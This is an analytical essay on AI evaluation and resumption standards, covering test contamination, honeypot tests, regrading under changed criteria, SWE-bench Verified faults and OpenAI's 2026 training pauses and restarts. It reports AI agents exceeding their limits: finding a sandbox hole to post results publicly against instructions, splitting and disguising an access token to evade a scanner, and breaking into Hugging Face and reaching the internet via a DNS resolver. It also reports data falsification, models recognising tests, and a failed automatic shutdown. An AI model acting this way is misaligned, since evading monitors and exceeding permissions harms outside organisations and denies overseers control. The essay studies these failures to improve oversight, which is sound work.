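ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model had learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

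OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Twenty cases give a coarse measure, since a model that can solve half of all such problems would usually score anywhere from 6 to 14. But Astra can't have memorized the two unreported flaws, and OpenAI also relied on expert-led tests when it concluded that Astra's abilities were Critical.

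Contamination in this test may have made the model look more dangerous than it was, so any error was on the cautious side. In a test of good behaviour, a model that has learned the expected answers will look safer than it is.

### A test based on an incident

OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident, in which agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark had broken into another company's systems. Staff took the hardest tasks from that benchmark and added a "honeypot", a second way to get the answer by attacking the surrounding infrastructure, which was off limits. According to the September 1 account, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried the honeypot in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never tried it.

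Training Astra on similar honeypots could have made the test unreliable. OpenAI says it didn't do this, although Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI also warns that the test has only two planted services, in unusually difficult challenges, so a rate of zero is limited evidence about Astra's behaviour elsewhere.

Another test in the same system card supports this. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This behaviour resembles the original incident, but none of it had appeared in the honeypot test. Evaluators need to test for a past incident,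 but they also need to check whether a good result holds when the setting changes.

### Changed criteria or a changed system

If the criteria and the system have both changed since the last test, a change in the score could come from either. A team can separate the two effects by grading the outputs of both builds under both versions of the criteria. Suppose the pharmacy company has raised its age limit for dose advice and now lets the system give doses printed on painkiller packets. It puts the same 1,000 questions to both builds and counts each build's failures under the old and new criteria.

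| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Old build | 60 | 90 |
| New build | 75 | 50 |

Under the new criteria, failures fell from 90 in the old build to 50 in the new one. Under the old criteria, they rose from 60 to 75, mostly because the new build quotes painkiller packets, as the company now wants it to. Comparing the old report with the new one mixes the two sets of criteria and shows only a slight improvement, from 60 failures to 50. The results under the new criteria should decide the approval, though the results under the old criteria help explain what changed.

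In the table, the effect of the new criteria on the number of failures depends on whether the criteria or the build is changed first. Changing the criteria first adds 30 failures, and changing the build then removes 40. In the opposite order, the new build adds 15 failures and the new criteria then remove 25. Both orders give a net drop of 10, so it is better to publish all four figures than to choose one order.

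The diagonal comparison can also hide a decline. If the old build had 60 failures under the old criteria and 40 under the new, and the new build had 80 and 55, the reports would show an improvement from 60 to 55 even though the new build was worse under both versions of the criteria.

The same judge has to grade both builds within each column, because judges' grading drifts over time. Regrading stored replies takes little work. OpenAI did something similar when it recalculated results from earlier system cards after developing a better way to filter noisy cases out of its tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning. But if the test itself changes what an agent encounters, stored outputs aren't enough, and the team has to run the old system again, so it needs to keep a working copy.

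On September 22, 2026, OpenAI updated several of its alignment tests and ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the new versions. The figures below are for the highest reasoning effort.

| Test | Model | First version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the honeypot | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Attacks on the honeypot | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a blocked action | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 7.3% |
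| Attempts to get round a blocked action | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

Sol's rate on the second test rose by almost half without a new model, so a comparison of Sol's old score with a later model's new one would have been off by that much. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the rise is due to chance, and it warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Astra did better in both columns.

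The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the test, also has to stay the same. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's performance on its simulated computer networks as an example of a result that depended materially on the harness.

### SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes a test turns out to be faulty even though neither the criteria nor the system has changed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI and expert engineers selected in 2024 from the larger SWE-bench. Developers across the industry used it to measure how well models write code, and OpenAI considers progress in this ability part of its *Preparedness Framework*.

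OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a specific function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

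Those 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the set, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have been mostly due to the limit of the test.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. The problems come from public projects, and AI developers often train models on their code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes that revealed what the hidden test required. The best score had risen by 6 points, or 30 problems, in six months. Those 30 may not be among the 31, but memorization could clearly account for a gain of that size.

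The errors push scores in opposite directions, so no fixed adjustment can correct an old score. If a developer kept its model's solutions, it can correct for the faulty problems by grading those solutions again with repaired tests. Regrading doesn't show whether the model remembered a solution, so dealing with contamination requires new problems. A large gap between two old scores is probably still meaningful, but a gap of a few points near the top isn't, and an approval that relied on such a small gap needs other evidence.

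The audit also looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it would have missed most tests that were too easy to pass, which matter more for safety. OpenAI had advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's follow-up audit, estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the advice. Human reviewers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

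The scores could have raised suspicion. The reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the tasks broken, which leaves 65.9 percent sound, yet the best model had passed 80.3 percent. The model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14 percent of the benchmark.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has worked out that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In Astra's system card, OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, evaluators can treat that test much like a contaminated one.

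Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning effort, 50.6 percent of samples included reasoning that the model might be in a test. At the next level down, the figure was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of possible testing and Apollo had only three days to test it.

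Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But the paper also describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

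Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes pointed out real errors in them. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company. However, the institute notes that in real incidents, other developers' models have wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated.

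A cautious evaluator can allow for a model recognising the test when calculating an upper limit on its failure rate. If the model gives no bad answers in 300 runs, its failure rate is probably below 1 percent. If it showed signs of recognising the test in half of those runs, only the other 150 are good evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 2 percent.

It is better to make the test harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, kept the earlier part of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn. Another model, asked to pick out the real session, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, and Sol's did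 in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, so the awareness it expressed doesn't explain its better result.

Awareness of being tested that Astra didn't express might still have affected its behaviour. Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, and OpenAI found it much better at controlling what that reasoning reveals. One way around this is to work on the model's internal activity instead of its words. In a 2025 experiment, also described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Evaluators outside the company usually can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internals.

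## Deciding whether to approve again

Before a suspended system goes back into use, somebody has to decide whether its test results are good enough. To decide fairly, they need a resumption standard, meaning conditions stated in advance for using or training the system again. OpenAI faced this decision several times in 2026. Its announcements describe in unusual detail what it stopped and restarted, but include much less about how good the evidence had to be.

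### OpenAI's suspensions and restarts

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Criterion that changed | Approval affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | OpenAI suspends an internal long-running model, then restores limited access | Monitoring has to cover whole sessions as well as single actions | Staff access to the model |
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halts research runs that could reach the internet | Runs need stronger isolation | Each kind of research work needs its own review |
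| Late July to August | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models for two weeks | Wider monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment | Training runs, the largest of which stays on hold |
| August 7 | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | The strictest security controls now apply to Astra | Astra work that falls short of them stops |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run | None on that day | The run resumes, while some smaller ones wait |
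| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient | The Critical rules apply to a model for the first time | Astra may go on to release |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses again after another escape | Frontier training loses all internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported | A planned October release doesn't get approval |

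The long-running model lost its approval because OpenAI had been judging actions one at a time. During one benchmark, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then made the public submission. Another time, a scanner blocked it for handling an access token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them at runtime. OpenAI concluded that a series of steps can be something nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable. It restored limited access after the replay of recorded incidents, and on July 20 reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

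A day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that fetched code packages for them. They used it to reach the internet and took test answers from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the deployment safeguards it had described the day before, in order to measure the models' full ability. The approval reported on July 20 covered staff using a model for work, so it did not apply to this test. OpenAI concluded that testing also needs stronger monitoring and protections.

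OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved. It also stopped its frontier-model runs in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon provided a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some needed changes first. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, the two-week training pause began in late July.

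By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, which makes sense because that work could make the rest safer to restart.

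Meanwhile, the August 7 finding had changed which rules applied to Astra. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. But the framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that this clause didn't apply yet, since it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. In earlier cases, though, it had treated a model as over a threshold because of the same kind of doubt.

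The large run that restarted on August 28 was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. So OpenAI never publicly regarded a model as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time, which is the situation the halt clause addresses.

It is hard to establish who made these decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. But in its announcements from July 20 to September 1, OpenAI wrote "we" and didn't name the person who approved a restart or report whether anyone objected. In July it said that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee about the new controls, and that it would review the incident with that committee and the advisory group.

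Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI did not extend the approval of the model's predecessor, released less than a month earlier, to the new version.

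### The September escape

On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training reached the internet again. Its task was to search an offline copy of the web. It found that it could still use a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

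The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect a successful attempt, and it did. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the response took five times as long as the half-hour OpenAI had set in August.

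OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. This time it said, while still paused, that it would resume only after validating the fix and doing more red-teaming. It resumed on October 1 with internet access barred for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Engineers had added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI didn't return the model that escaped to training and planned a fresh run with better alignment, so it approved the environment again but not the model.

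This restart is easier to assess than the one in August because it had stated conditions, though "additional" red-teaming could mean a day's work or a month's. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that its testing agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. How well those tests support the October 1 restart depends on how many of these security holes engineers had closed by then. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. METR's report covers the monitoring as it stood on July 21, so it is stronger evidence against the August restart than against the October one.

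### An exit condition that the company defines for itself

Critics of the July decisions objected that OpenAI had restored a suspended model without publishing the standard it had to meet. Without that standard, readers can't tell whether new safeguards that caught "considerably more" bad actions caught enough. The critics also called the halt clause for Critical models circular, because OpenAI has to stop until its safeguards meet a standard that OpenAI hasn't written yet.

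The clause requires the company to write a standard, and the framework defines the severe harm that safeguards must sufficiently minimise, so the clause isn't quite circular. But it doesn't specify how much minimisation is sufficient. The company can decide that after it knows which safeguards it has, and outsiders can't check whether it chose the threshold to fit them. Review by the Safety and Security Committee helps if the committee is willing to refuse approval, but the public still doesn't learn what the committee would have refused.

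Other developers' frameworks have the same gap. They are fairly specific about which capabilities should trigger action, but describe the response with phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". The main exception is the security of model weights, for which RAND, a US research institute, has defined five levels according to the attackers a company can withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states.

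A standard for resuming training could be simple and still include numbers. Suppose a developer announces that training may resume once its automatic shutdown has worked in 59 out of 59 simulated escapes. A shutdown that fails 5 percent of the time would pass this test with probability 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. If the developer wants to allow one failure, it needs 93 simulated escapes to keep that probability below 5 percent. A test of the whole chain, from the first alert to the stopped run, might have exposed the September fault before a real escape did.

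A company may have good reason to keep some of this private, because attackers could study a detailed description of the monitoring, and so could future models if it ended up in their training data. But it can publish the number of escapes and the pass mark while keeping the escapes themselves secret. It should publish both before it knows the results, as with any other held-out test.

### What OpenAI now requires before training continues

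On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines that go some way towards answering its critics. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have reached that level yet. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, gives the main steps:

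1. The training team documents its alignment training, its containment and its monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
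4. Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could void the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect at once.

The fifth step is an invalidation procedure, which most approvals lack. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the guidelines also call for training systems that let staff easily trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers. Without this tracing, a developer could retire the model that escaped in September and still train its replacement on that model's output.

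The vetoes are useful because a single doubtful executive can stop a run. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 60 percent chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, all three miss it 6.4 percent of the time (0.4³). But they all read the same document from the same team, so the real figure is probably higher. The dissent report should help, since it gives them a second account of the risk. The reviewers with a veto all work for the company, while the board's committee reportedly has access but no veto.

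One rule in the guidelines wouldn't have stopped the September run. It calls for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but in September somebody acknowledged the alert after three minutes and the agent stayed online. The August rule was better on this point because it required staff to pause unless they could show that the alert was false.

OpenAI's account of November 18 describes a stronger mechanism. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, even if the researcher's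 own program has no stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research models also stop.

That removes most of the delay after somebody gives the order. In September the delay came earlier, between the acknowledgement and the order, so the automatic trigger matters more than the 35 seconds. The account is also less definite about authority than about engineering. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, though this doesn't appear to be compulsory every time, and the board's committee oversees them. As reported, the requirements specify reviewers, kinds of test and response times, but no permitted failure rate, so the critics' main objection still applies.

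### A higher bar for coming back

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. The developers then study the capability and add precautions. They resume only once they reach a safety threshold, which is higher than the threshold that triggers a pause.

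Thermostats similarly switch the heating on and off at different temperatures, so that small fluctuations don't keep flipping it. Safety scores fluctuate too. Suppose a developer pauses any system that scores below 80, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A paused system whose true level is 79 has a 31 percent chance of scoring at least 80 on a retest, and an 84 percent chance of doing so at least once in five retests. If it must score at least 84 to resume, those chances fall to 0.6 and 3 percent. But a system that has really improved to 85 would then pass a single retest only 69 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent with a threshold of 80.

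A second argument for the higher bar, separate from fluctuation, is that an incident is evidence against the safeguards, so the developer needs stronger evidence to regain its earlier confidence. For example, a developer that is 95 percent sure its safeguards are good becomes 99.4 percent sure after they pass a test that good safeguards pass 95 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. If an incident has cut its confidence to 50 percent before the test, one pass raises it only to about 90 percent, and it needs three independent passes to exceed 99.4 percent.

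The obvious complaint is that it is unfair to treat two systems with a true level of 82 differently because only one of them once fell below 80. This unfairness seems tolerable, because the developer knows something about the paused system that it doesn't know about the other. A more serious problem is that a developer might avoid tests that could trigger a pause, knowing how hard it would be to get out of one. The remedy is probably to make the tests compulsory and have someone other than the developer choose when they happen.

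Alaga and Schuett don't define adequate precautions for each capability, so their proposal sets the order of the two bars but not their heights. They also warn that coordinated pauses could break competition law, and TechSpot links an antitrust lawsuit to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow down. OpenAI has since proposed that developers share rules and show adequate safeguards before each new threshold, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a secondary summary, the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

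### Authority over the rules at Anthropic

Anthropic only partly separates the power to change its rules from the power to apply them. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two officers normally approve the Risk Reports, so if a model were about to miss a requirement, they could propose relaxing it but would need the board's approval.

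Under the policy, outside reviewers also examine certain Risk Reports and may see passages left out of the public version. Since version 3.2, the Trust has had more say over these reviews. This helps protect resumption decisions, because reviewers have less reason to agree with management if management can't easily replace them. However, the company still decides whether to resume after the outsiders review the report.

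Anthropic's duty to reconsider certain past decisions about internal use in light of new information is a form of retrospective review. OpenAI carried out another form after the Hugging Face incident, when it searched the records of what its agents had done. By October 23 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to KSL. In the search, OpenAI found a breach of an Australian government health portal from June, before the July suspensions. It had let that work proceed, and without the search it might never have learned that its reasons for allowing the work were wrong.

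Retrospective tests need more caution. Based on such tests, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This supports its approval of released models, but not the approval of the evaluation, which ran with those safeguards off.

A company could apply both kinds of review whenever its criteria change. Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear whether a new threshold counts as new information, so it would help to add a sentence requiring the review when a threshold changes.

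### When the criteria get looser

So far the criteria have mostly become stricter. When they become looser, a company may resume work it would previously have had to stop, without having made anything safer.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, which GovAI traces to the first version. Anthropic's announcement said that in a wide range of cases, nobody could yet show clearly whether a model was dangerous, and that politics had turned against regulation. It also said that a single company would find some of the higher requirements very hard to meet without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, it said, but this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also argued more broadly that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest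 protections set the pace.

Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old commitment had provided such a moment. It also gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and its removal suggests that the company may drop other commitments when they become hard to keep.

If a company expects to break a promise, it is better to withdraw it openly beforehand than to reinterpret it conveniently when it comes due. But Anthropic's argument about competitors justifies accepting a risk without showing that the risk is small. A Risk Report that relies on this argument should state that it does so in its first paragraph.

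OpenAI's framework contains a clause on the same problem. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. First it must:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

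The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can use a rival's model instead. This is persuasive when both models offer the same dangerous help, but much less so for misaligned behaviour, because a rival's badly contained agent doesn't make OpenAI's any less likely to break into servers.

The last condition also protects less than it appears to. If OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on a hypothetical scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards that score 40, OpenAI could drop to 50 and remain more protective. A third company with a similar clause, which had matched OpenAI at 80, could then cite both of them to justify lowering its own safeguards. The least careful developer ends up determining the minimum for everyone, which is the outcome Anthropic warns about. The assessment of overall risk should prevent this, but it works only if each company counts the effect of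 its own move on the others.

Combining the two companies' procedures would make them stronger. A developer that wants to lower its safety criteria because of a rival should need approval from its board and an independent body, as at Anthropic, and should have to acknowledge the change publicly, as at OpenAI.

### Passing the new criteria after failing the old

A system that failed the old criteria can sometimes pass the new ones fairly. It depends mostly on why the developer loosened them.

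| Reason for loosening | What the old failure still means | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion measured the wrong thing | Little, if the fault in the criterion caused the failure | The fault, and the result after regrading |
| The criterion asked for more than the risk requires | A good deal, until evidence from elsewhere supports the lower bar | That evidence, and whether the developer had it before the failure |
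| Rivals already create the same risk | Everything, because the system is as dangerous as before | The added risk, the rival's conduct and the name of whoever accepted it |

The SWE-bench Verified audit belongs in the first row because some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions. If a model failed only because of those tests, the failure should not count against it.

The middle row causes the most trouble, because a developer can nearly always find an argument that its old bar was too high. Suppose a company has five defensible ways to revise its criteria, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of letting a particular unacceptable system through. Even an honest company that looks for a revision after the system has failed then has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that lets the system through.

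Relaxing a requirement shortly before applying it can create suspicion. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, relaxed the security requirement to defend against insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put the corresponding level of protection into force for Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt criticised the late weakening. The narrower requirement may have been right, since sophisticated insiders are extremely hard to defend against and Anthropic meant this level mainly for less capable attackers. But readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's security would have passed the earlier version, which Anthropic could have made clear in one sentence by giving the result under both versions.

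A few checks make a loosened standard more believable. The developer can apply the new standard to every system that failed the old one, not only to the system it wants to release. It can ask people to judge whether the revision is sensible without telling them which systems failed. It can ask itself whether it would have tightened the standard if equally good evidence had suggested the old one was too lenient.

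If OpenAI ever revises its alignment tests and then releases GPT-6.1 Astra, the announcement should include the model's results on both the new tests and the ones it failed in September, and list any changes engineers made to the model between the two rounds of testing. If they made none, the revision is the only justification for the release, and the reasons for it deserve as much scrutiny as the model.
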